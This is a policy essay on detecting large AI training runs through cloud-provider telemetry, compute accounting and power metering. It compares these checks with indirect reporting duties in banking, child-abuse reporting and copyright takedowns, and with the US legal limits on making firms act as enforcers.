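Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well software could recognize training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including temperature, power draw and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, in machines with up to eight chips each. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time and mistook other work for training in 3.06% of cases. It did worse on disguised training, catching only 43% to 87% of the hardest cases, which were designed by someone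 who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. When disguised training was spread over several chips, it caught at least 99.6%. That is encouraging because nobody trains a frontier model on one chip, but the tests covered at most eight chips per machine, and a frontier training run might use 20,000.

An error rate of 3% sounds small, but it matters a great deal when most customers are innocent. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers that aren't training models and ten that are doing so secretly, and the rates in the study apply to each customer as a whole. The classifier flags

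1,000 × 3.06% ≈ 31 innocent customers

and probably all ten of the others. Three out of four flags are wrong. A provider that automatically cut off everyone it flagged would mostly be punishing people who had done nothing.

The provider can reduce the problem by asking customers what they are doing. Under a procedure that Heim and colleagues outline, a large customer declares its intended use, the provider compares the declaration with the readings, and someone follows up if they don't match. The provider doesn't need a classifier to identify a training run that the customer has declared. The 31 innocent customers would be contacted, and most of them could probably explain what they were doing. Longer observation should also help, since a training run that lasts for months gives the provider many chances to correct a mistaken reading.

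A sensor outside the chip gives similar results. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their method separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. An improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98%. Concealment is expensive for a customer that loses half its training speed on $144 million worth of chips. But these results come from one chip, and somebody would have to install and guard the probes.

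This software also goes out of date. Heim and colleagues warn that the patterns depend on how developers design and train their models, so providers would need to retrain their classifiers as those methods change. This is another reason to give providers a short list of specified checks, as long as the regulator keeps the list current.

### Adding up the compute

Estimating the amount of compute is simpler. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and it can begin with the bill:

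chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds = total operations

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer gets. In practice it is well below 100%, because chips often wait for data from memory or from one another. If each of the 20,000 chips has a peak of 10^15 operations a second and the customer gets 40% of it, each chip performs the 400 trillion useful operations a second assumed earlier. The customer therefore still reaches 10^25 operations in about 14 days and 10^26 in about 145. By the end of the 150-day booking, the total is 1.04 × 10^26.

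The provider knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the booking, but the bill doesn't show utilization. At 39% utilization, this customer would end up just above California's threshold, and at 38% just below it. Heim and colleagues assume 34% in a calculation of their own. At that rate, this customer would use about 8.8 × 10^25 operations and wouldn't need a safety plan. The total also depends on the number format, because chips work faster on shorter numbers.

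The provider can narrow the range by measuring utilization instead of assuming it. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have carried out, and power use and network traffic give rougher estimates. These measurements involve more monitoring of the customer, so a sensible rule would require them only when the bill leaves real doubt about whether the customer crossed a threshold. The bill leaves almost no doubt about the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, because a customer that used the whole booking for one model would stay below it only if utilization was under 4%.

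Even an exact total covers everything the customer ran, which may include several models or none. The customer could have used its 1.04 × 10^26 operations to train a single model that needs a plan in California, or eleven models that each fall just short of the EU's threshold. It could also have trained nothing and spent 150 days answering users' questions. The total is therefore an upper limit on the computation used to train any one model during the booking. That is enough to clear a customer whose chips couldn't have performed 10^26 operations even at full speed, because it can't have trained a model that large there. For other customers, the total is only a reason to ask questions.

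### What the provider can't see

The provider in the example can work out from the booking, the meter and the chips' readings that a named company probably trained one or more large models between two dates, using at most a certain amount of compute. It can't tell what data the company used, so it wouldn't know whether a model was trained on thousands of virus genomes. It also can't tell whether the company ran the tests listed in its safety plan, or what the results were.

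Cloud companies design their systems so that they normally can't inspect customers' code and data. They could change that, but Heim and colleagues consider routine access unacceptable, and customers with valuable secrets would probably agree. (How far a government could lawfully demand such access is a separate question.)

Confidential computing, which uses a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read, might let a developer prove a particular fact without revealing the rest. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system in which the developer loads its encrypted model into the sealed area and an auditor loads an encrypted test. The machine runs the test and signs a record that ties the score to digital fingerprints of the model and the test. A user can later check that the model answering her questions has the same fingerprint as the one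 that passed.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 questions from each of three standard tests. It worked, but it ran about 100 times slower than the same model on an ordinary AI chip. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on the ordinary chip. They expect newer chips with sealed areas could cut the cost to about five times the cost of using an ordinary chip. The technology they examined couldn't spread a sealed model over several AI chips, so it can't yet be used for frontier models.

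The method also requires everyone to trust the maker of the sealed hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon, itself a cloud provider and an AI developer. A signed record proves only that the test took place and what the score was, so a developer could still choose an easy test. For now, a regulator that wants to know whether a model is safe has to ask the developer or send someone to test the model.

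### Several providers, or none

A customer can cross a threshold without any one provider seeing it, as in the earlier example of two providers with 10,000 chips each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, notes that classification also becomes less accurate when training is spread over several providers.

Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic. They analyzed ways a developer might split up its work to escape regulation, and concluded that a method based on realistic assumptions about providers' abilities could detect them efficiently. The method depends on each provider being able to recognize training on its own machines, as Rahman and Tajdari point out, so it shares the classifiers' weaknesses.

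Heim and colleagues recommend recording how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much it uses. A company that performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second for two months reaches a total of only about 4 × 10^25, but it is working at the pace of a frontier developer. An agency could ask the company what it did in the other months. This works only if the company's providers report to the same agency, or to agencies that share records, and a provider abroad may do neither.

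Developers that own their chips have no outside provider, and they control the software that reports on the machines. Rahman and Tajdari say that in this case their method would need hardware that stops the operator from tampering with the readings. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for signs of use that remain visible when neither the chip nor the machine around it can be trusted. The response times of the chip and its memory gave some indication of how heavily the chip was working, but not of what it was working on.

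A large data center is at least hard to hide. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that a facility with about 20,000 H100s would draw an average of 32 megawatts, enough to power 26,000 homes. It also estimates that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts. So a government can probably find the building in the running example even if nobody reports it.

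The government could then put a meter on the power line. Training alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and a pause while the chips exchange results, and this rhythm shows up in the whole building's electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise they tried hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, an operator using that disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model.

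These figures look good for a device that the operator doesn't control. But Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power readings instead of measuring them in a real data center, and they acknowledge that other workloads with a similar pattern of power use would also set off the alarm. A regulator could reasonably use such a meter to decide which buildings to inspect, but shouldn't use it to decide whom to fine.

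### When capable models need less compute

All these methods get better at finding big training runs, but they help less if dangerous models come from smaller ones. The best evidence so far that this is happening is Anthropic's statement of December 4, 2026, that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far fewer. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, adds that he thinks a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss highly capable models, and that he said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules.

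Anthropic hasn't published exact totals, so suppose one of these models took 5 × 10^25 operations. The 20,000 chips would finish the run in 72 days. A provider that caught every run above 10^26 operations would still not report this one.

The figure apparently includes later rounds of training as well as the original run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post calls the news really bad for international agreements based on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. If he is right, California's threshold still covers the largest models, but it misses models just below them that would have led the field a few months earlier.

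Developers have several ways to get more capability from less computing power. Cravath (2026), in a legal digest, points to distillation and to designs that send each request to only a small part of the model. Companies also put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Much of the computing in that stage is inference, used to produce the attempts, so a provider may find it harder to classify than the original training run.

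Users can also get better answers from some models by letting them reason for longer, and training thresholds don't count that compute. The provider can measure it, and Heim and colleagues note that it indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. But heavy use might mean that a model is powerful or just popular.

### Lower thresholds, capability tests and rules for firms

The obvious reply is to lower the threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and would have more models brought under the rules. A company that asks for a rule that burdens itself deserves some credit, though a large developer can bear the burden more easily than a small one.

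A lower threshold would require providers to check many more customers. At $2 per chip per hour and the utilization assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, 10^25 about $14 million and 10^24 about $1.4 million. Hardly anyone can spend $139 million on one model, but thousands of companies and universities could afford $1.4 million. Thorough identity checks are practical because there are few customers to check, so lawmakers can lower the threshold tenfold once, perhaps twice, before the checks start to cover ordinary researchers.

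Lawmakers could instead regulate models by what they can do. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a capabilities index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years it studied as in the two before, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A threshold based on such scores would reflect improvements that don't show up in a count of operations.

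Capability tests require a trained model and access to it, which a cloud provider may not have. During training, a developer can measure the model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed as a basis for limits. Only the developer sees the loss, and Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss whatever that stage adds. Capability tests therefore suit duties on developers. A provider could at most check that a model has passed before helping to run it for millions of users.

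Rules aimed at firms fit a provider's records much better, because a bill totals what a customer buys, not what goes into each model. A law could cover any company that buys more than a set amount of AI computing in a year, however it divides the work between models or between training and inference. The provider would report the total, and the company would explain to the regulator what it was for. SB 53 already uses revenue to decide which developers bear its full duties. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August that many of the regulations his company favored had exempted firms below a certain level of revenue or spending. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that the public should see how developers divide their compute.

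A rule of this kind would catch some companies that only run other people's models, though they could clear themselves quickly. It would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by distilling a larger one. A cloud provider would have little chance of noticing that company either. The larger model's developer would have a better chance, because distillation requires collecting many of that model's answers.

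## How have indirect duties worked in banking and online services?

Older indirect duties have given investigators useful leads, but nobody knows how much crime they have prevented. They have also encouraged companies to file millions of reports that nobody reads, and to drop customers or remove material without good reason. Banking has had these duties longest, and proposals for checks on compute customers borrow most from it.

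### What banks report, and who reads it

A US bank must verify its customers' identities and monitor their accounts. It also sends two main kinds of report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). It files a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The second kind, a suspicious activity report, requires judgment, unlike the first. The bank generally files one when it notices a transaction of $5,000 or more that looks like part of a crime, or a string of smaller deposits that seems designed to avoid a currency transaction report.

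About 335,000 banks, casinos and other businesses and individuals file reports of some kind. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), they sent 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, or about 13,000 a day, and 21.5 million cash reports.

For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. More than 72% had used bank reports in their work between 2015 and 2018, most often to find new suspects or expand a case.

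It is harder to tell how much difference the reports make. The tax agency's criminal investigators found at least one report linked to the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7% of their cases began with a report. The lower figure better shows what the duty adds, because anyone who handles a lot of cash will be in the database. But investigators might have opened some of those cases without a report.

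Most of the reports that US banks must file on cash transactions over $10,000 go unread. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counted roughly 167 million filed over ten years, and found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. If the Treasury had raised the threshold with inflation since 1972, it would have reached about $72,880 by 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports. Unread reports can still be useful, because police may later search them for a new suspect, but the same argument would justify collecting almost anything.

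### How much criminal money do the checks stop?

The best-known and bleakest estimate comes from Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), which concluded that money-laundering controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes his figures: authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while banks and other businesses spend $300 billion on compliance. European figures are a little higher. According to Statewatch's *Crime pays well says Europol report* (2016), Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that authorities froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%.

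All these percentages divide the amount seized by the amount criminals earn, and both figures are uncertain, the second more so. Most EU countries didn't keep central statistics on what they seized, according to Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU*, and estimates of criminal earnings rest on many assumptions. Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that his findings can't be definitive.

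The percentages also can't measure deterrence. Suppose criminals earn $100 billion and police seize $1 billion. The seizure rate is 1% whether bank checks may have discouraged another $20 billion of crime or none. Not every seizure begins with a bank, either. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) goes about as far as the evidence allows in saying that the American system is expensive and "seems far from effective", but that its efficacy is hard to measure.

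GAO estimated that compliance cost 11 banks of different sizes between $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. This was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and under 1% at each of the three largest. Identity checks accounted for 29% of the costs and reporting for 28%.

Some of the burden of indirect duties falls on customers. The banks in GAO's study limited their higher-risk business to keep compliance costs down, which can leave lawful customers without accounts. The cannabis trade, which is legal in many US states but not under federal law, provides rare evidence of this. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) states that about 13% of banks' reports on cannabis businesses record that the bank ended the relationship, and roughly 80% flag nothing suspicious beyond the type of business.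 These are shares of reports, not of customers, and few other trades are in the same legal position.

### Why firms report too much

FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. A bank that sends a useless report loses only the time it took to write. Suppose a report costs $100 of staff time and a missed crime brings a $1 million fine. The bank should then report any transaction with more than this chance of being criminal:

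$100 ÷ $1,000,000 = 1 in 10,000.

At that margin, 9,999 of every 10,000 reports concern innocent people.

Too many reports can also mean fewer arrests. Say that ten of a bank's customers are criminals. A selective bank sends 100 reports and catches eight of them. A frightened bank sends 10,000 reports and catches all ten. An agency with time to read 200 reports a year finds all eight criminals in the first case. In the second it reads one report in fifty, and if it picks them at random it finds one criminal every five years. (Software that ranks or searches the reports reduces the loss, but doesn't remove it.)

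Banks could target their reports better if they knew which ones had helped. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that the Treasury and some police agencies measured this but didn't consistently share the results. Three years later, GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that most law enforcement agencies weren't tracking which reports had helped.

### Child abuse reports

US online companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. Just over 300 companies sent them, and five of those companies accounted for more than 75% of the total.

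These companies often have a clearer signal than banks do. After its analysts have checked an image at least three times, NCMEC adds the image's "hash", a digital fingerprint, to a list that companies can match against their own files. By the end of 2025, it had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had volunteered to use them.

Companies can over-report even when the signal is clear, as Amazon did in the worst case on record. Amazon scanned public web data for known child sexual abuse images before training its AI models on it, and reported 1,098,047 possible matches in 2025. None of the reports contained enough information for police to act on. Amazon's staff later reviewed them and confirmed only 4,376, which meant that 99.6% were false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).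 By then the reports had distorted the public statistics, because they made up most of the 1.5 million reports that NCMEC had counted as involving generative AI.

Feedback seems to have helped. More than 90% of xAI's reports were originally useless to police because they contained so little information about the user. After NCMEC complained in 2025, xAI sent all its past reports again with more detail, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). In April 2026 the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, wrote to eight companies about their faults. By August, NCMEC had told him that all eight had improved, and Amazon had begun human review and withdrawn its false reports. Grassley is describing the results of his own letters, and his account doesn't show whether police caught more offenders. But the changes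 it lists are specific, and eight letters were enough to reach the companies that sent 81% of the reports.

Companies also need legal permission to scan for child sexual abuse material. When EU law stopped allowing platforms to do this voluntarily in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The permission lapsed again on April 3, 2026.

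### Copyright, and why firms remove too much

Under a 1998 US law, a website isn't liable for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner sends a notice. Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbor. The user can object with a counter-notice.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, drew a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from more than 108 million, nearly all sent to Google's web search over six months of 2013. Law students checked the sample by hand and found that 28.4% of the requests were questionable in some way, including 4.2% in which the material didn't match the work the sender claimed to own. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, 70.2% were questionable, or 36.8% after excluding one person who had sent more than half of the requests.

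Critics say this exaggerates the problem. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, from C-IP2, a center at George Mason University, points out that the 4.2% amounts to about 77 requests, and that about 281 others raised only doubts about compliance with the law's formal requirements. This is a good reason not to read 28.4% as the share of wrongful removals. But Urban and colleagues couldn't see the disputed material in 26% of cases, and assumed the sender was right unless something else suggested otherwise. Google helped pay for the research but had no say in the methods or results.

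Interviews with nearly three dozen online services and notice senders explain why bad requests succeed. Most services removed material when they were unsure, and four removed everything they were asked to. One described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". A court can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, whereas someone who sends a false notice owes only the damage that the victim can prove.

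Suppose a website earns $2 a year from a user's video and receives a notice that is almost certainly wrong. If there is one chance in 10,000 that keeping the video will end in the maximum award, the expected cost is

$150,000 × 1/10,000 = $15,

so the website removes a video that is probably lawful. The user could object, but counter-notices are so rare that many services had never received one. The safe harbor makes this worse, because it rewards removal whether or not the notice was right. A safe harbor for carrying out a fair check would give the website less reason to remove lawful videos.

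### FOSTA

In April 2018 Congress made it a crime to run an online platform with the intent to promote prostitution, with a heavier penalty for recklessly contributing to sex trafficking. Under the law, known as FOSTA, people who run platforms can go to prison, but they must work out for themselves how to avoid prosecution because the law doesn't specify what platforms should check or report.

GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new crime in almost three years, and that no victim had received restitution or damages. Prosecutors could already charge such platforms with racketeering or money laundering, and had done so in most of the 11 or more cases they had brought since 2014.

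Even so, many platforms moved their servers and domain names overseas, and buyers and sellers scattered across dozens of sites, which made it harder for police to gather evidence. GAO couldn't tell how much of this was due to FOSTA, because the authorities had seized Backpage, by far the largest platform, five days before the law took effect. According to Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform*, the law probably put sex workers at greater risk by pushing some of them onto the street. The GAO official responsible for the review told Filter magazine that it might be premature to call the law useless after three years.

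### What compute has in common with these markets

Four duties are too few to prove what makes an indirect duty work, especially since they differ in many ways, but they suggest some features to look for. These features overlap with Kraakman's conditions for using gatekeepers.

| Feature | In the older duties | In large-scale compute |
|---|---|---|
| Few intermediaries | NCMEC could take up faults with the eight companies that sent most reports; FinCEN has about 335,000 filers | Yes: three providers serve most developers |
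| Clear signals | Cash totals and image hashes are easy to check; "suspicious" behavior is not | Partly: the size of an order is clear, but not whether the model is dangerous |
| Feedback from the state | Child abuse reports improved after complaints; banks seldom learn which reports helped | Possible, because an agency could answer every report |
| Safe harbor | Copyright law protects websites that remove material, even wrongly | None yet; much would depend on which conduct it protected |

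The difference in scale strongly favors compute. If providers reported 500 very large orders a year, ten officials could split them and spend a week on each, whereas FinCEN receives 500 reports about every ten minutes. A criminal can also open a dozen bank accounts for almost nothing, while renting 20,000 chips for 150 days costs about $144 million.

A large bill also makes a provider more likely to accept a customer it should refuse. In the earlier example, fear of a $100 million fine led a provider to turn away small laboratories. If it makes 20% on the $144 million booking, its profit is $28.8 million, and the fine would have to be almost 29% likely before refusing the booking made financial sense. Small customers therefore face the over-removal that Urban and colleagues found, while the large customers who matter most for safety are more likely to be accepted despite doubts about them.

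Because the cash threshold in banking never changed, inflation pushed more and more harmless transactions over it. A fixed compute threshold will also catch more harmless customers as chips get cheaper, but unlike the cash threshold, it may also miss more dangerous models.

In other ways, compute is the harder case. Banks and police can learn what money laundering looks like from decades of convictions, and NCMEC has millions of confirmed images. No one has a collection of training runs that led to catastrophe, so an agency could rarely tell a provider whether its warning had been right. Bank errors are also easier to repair than the release of a pathogen, which nobody could recall. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to a FinCEN recovery program, and its partners froze half of the money.

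A data center can't move overseas as easily as a website, but its customers can easily rent chips abroad. If strict checks drove developers to do so, the agency could no longer monitor them, much as American police lost sources of evidence when the platforms left the country.

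## What legal limits stop a state from turning firms into enforcers?

A government can usually require a cloud provider to record who rents its chips. Requiring the provider to search customers' work is much harder to justify legally, in both the European Union and the United States. US law also limits what officials can order without a statute, what they can make a developer publish, and how hard they can pressure a company in private.

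### Banks, hotels and their records

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require banks to record customers' identities, copy certain checks and report cash transactions over $10,000. Banks soon sued, arguing that this made them government agents in the surveillance of citizens. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a bank doesn't search or seize anything by keeping a record, at least when the government needs legal process, such as a summons, to see it.

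The banks also objected that the Act was aimed at their customers. The Court agreed that it mainly was but said this made no difference. A bank is a party to every check drawn on it and benefits from the wide use of checks, so the Court said banks were "not conscripted neutrals". Banks were also the easiest party to identify, and many had already kept such records voluntarily.

A cloud provider is in much the same position. It signs the contract for the 20,000 chips, meters their use and earns $144 million from them. Courts would almost certainly uphold a law that made it record the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates. They would probably also uphold a duty to report such orders automatically, since the Court upheld the duty to report cash transactions. But the Court decided only the banks' rights on reporting, because none of the depositors who sued had claimed to make a cash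 transaction large enough to report. Two of the six justices in the majority also warned that a significant extension of the reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions.

A state that can require firms to keep records may still face limits on inspecting them. Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' names, addresses and license plates, keep the register for 90 days, and show it to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. Motel owners challenged the inspections and won in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The Supreme Court held that an owner must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative law judge, before facing a penalty. Nobody had challenged the duty to keep the register, and the Court left it in place.

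An AI agency could easily meet this requirement by sending the provider an administrative subpoena, which is typically a simple form and doesn't require probable cause. A neutral official would get involved only if the provider objected. Emergencies are an exception, so the agency wouldn't have to wait while a model attacked other computers.

The Court applies a looser standard to "closely regulated" industries, but it had recognized only four in 45 years (liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards) when it refused to add hotels. It reasoned that running a hotel does not inherently pose a clear and significant risk to the public. A cloud provider looks more like a hotel than a gun shop because most of its customers are harmless, but a frontier developer might be closer to the gun shop.

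Courts can also block bulk reporting requirements. In 2019 a federal judge, relying on *Patel*, temporarily blocked a New York City law that would have required home-rental platforms such as Airbnb to hand over data on their hosts every month. A compute law that required reports only on orders big enough for frontier training would be easier to defend than one that required reports on every customer.

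### The customer's own claim

The customer may also have rights in the provider's records. Under the third-party doctrine, a person who voluntarily gives information to a company can't expect it to stay private from the government. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) points out that, read broadly, the doctrine would leave a vast amount of digital information unprotected. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to apply it to 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone, because the records revealed a great deal about his life and hardly anyone can manage without a phone.

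The Court went further on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, which makes a technology company identify the phones near a place at a certain time. Six justices held that obtaining the location data was a search despite the third-party doctrine, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the case involved only a few hours of data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

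An agency that asks a cloud provider to name every customer above a compute threshold is also starting with a pattern and asking who fits it. But a company's bill for chips reveals very little about anyone's private life, and the Court said in *Shultz* that businesses have no unqualified right to conduct their affairs in secret. *Chatrie* could matter more to developers, whose users may tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else. As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no federal court decision on whether users can expect those conversations to stay private. Investigators appear to be getting warrants for some of the conversations anyway, under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. That law also covers cloud providers, and it requires anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the kind of data.

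### When a provider becomes the state's agent

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, binds only the government and those acting for it. A company that scans its own servers on its own initiative therefore needs no warrant. US law on child sexual abuse material depends on this distinction. Federal law requires companies to report the material they become aware of but doesn't require them to look for it, as the Department of Justice (2021) told the Supreme Court in a case about Google. In *United States v. Stevenson*, a federal appeals court held that the duty to report didn't by itself make the internet company AOL a government agent when it chose to scan.

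In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), another appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, examined what happens after a provider makes a report. AOL's filter recognized the digital fingerprint of one of four images attached to an email from Walter Ackerman. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, the clearinghouse for such reports, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four images. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, concluded that NCMEC was a government entity or at least a government agent, and that the analyst had conducted a search. In the end, the courts still admitted the evidence under an exception.

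Gorsuch's opinion shows how a provider could become a government agent, though it didn't treat AOL as one. He relied on *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned federal rules that required private railroads to drug-test some employees and allowed them to test others. The government conceded that the required tests made the railroads its agents. The Supreme Court held that the optional tests did too, because the government had encouraged, endorsed and participated in them.

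A law that ordered compute providers to run a classifier on every customer's chips, or to read customers' code, would resemble the required drug tests. Strong encouragement might also be enough to turn a company's search into the government's. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) warned Congress that incentives to scan for abuse material could have this effect. Lawmakers could not safely avoid the problem by having a nonprofit review what the providers send in, since NCMEC is itself a nonprofit.

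SB 53 raises this question in an unusual way because it holds developers to their own safety frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to monitor users, and a user's conversation reached the police, the user could argue that the state had ordered the search. That argument is weak as long as developers are free to leave monitoring out of their frameworks.

An agent of the government may still search if the search is reasonable. In *Skinner* the Court allowed railroads to test employees without warrants because the tests were meant to prevent accidents rather than to help prosecutors. A compute law would have the best chance of being upheld if it served a similar safety purpose, relied on power and network readings instead of customers' files, and kept the results out of ordinary criminal cases.

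Appeals courts also disagree about what officials may do with an automated flag. Three of them let police open a file without a warrant if a provider's software has matched it with a known image. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the home states of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, doesn't allow this unless an employee has looked at the file first. Those three courts relied partly on the accuracy of this matching. A classifier that mistakes 3% of innocent work for AI training is much less reliable.

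### Orders to build something

Sometimes the government needs a company's skills more than its records. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the FBI was investigating illegal gambling and wanted help installing a device that records the numbers dialed from a phone. The Supreme Court held that a judge could order the phone company to help under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. The Court noted that the suspects were using the company's lines, the FBI couldn't do the job alone, and the company would be paid for help that took little effort.

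In 2016, after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI asked for much more. At its request, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the passcode protections on one attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, arguing that the All Writs Act didn't let a court make it design a tool to defeat its own security. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no appeals court settled the question. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge had sided with Apple, partly because Congress had considered giving the government that power but hadn't done so.

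By these standards, a judge could probably order a provider to switch off a customer's chips, because this takes little effort and providers already do it. An order to invent a way of recognizing dangerous models would be closer to the Apple case. But in both cases, judges were acting without a specific statute. Congress can require more, and in 1994 it made phone companies design their networks so that police with legal authority could tap them.

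### What a developer must publish, and what it may release

The First Amendment protects companies from being made to speak as well as from being silenced. Courts are more lenient toward laws that make a business disclose plain facts about what it sells than toward laws that require disclosures involving opinions on a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a California law that made large social media platforms report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about such content. The court found that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment.

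SB 53 is easier to defend because it requires developers to disclose how they test for a narrow set of catastrophes, which is closer to requiring a carmaker to disclose its crash tests. A developer could still object that the chance of a model helping a terrorist is a matter of opinion, and that the state is making the developer publish an opinion it doesn't hold. But the law lets developers write their own frameworks, which weakens that objection. A requirement to explain a model's political leanings would be much harder to defend.

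Stopping the release of a model's weights is harder to justify, partly because it is unclear whether weights are speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way programmers read code, although they do produce text. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as open and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

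If weights are speech, requiring a license to publish them is a prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and to justify one the government has to show something like a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. A licensing law for AI could copy those safeguards, and the only significant drawback would be that officials would have less time to test a model.

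The free speech issue matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers isn't publishing the weights, so it would have to argue instead that the model's answers are speech.

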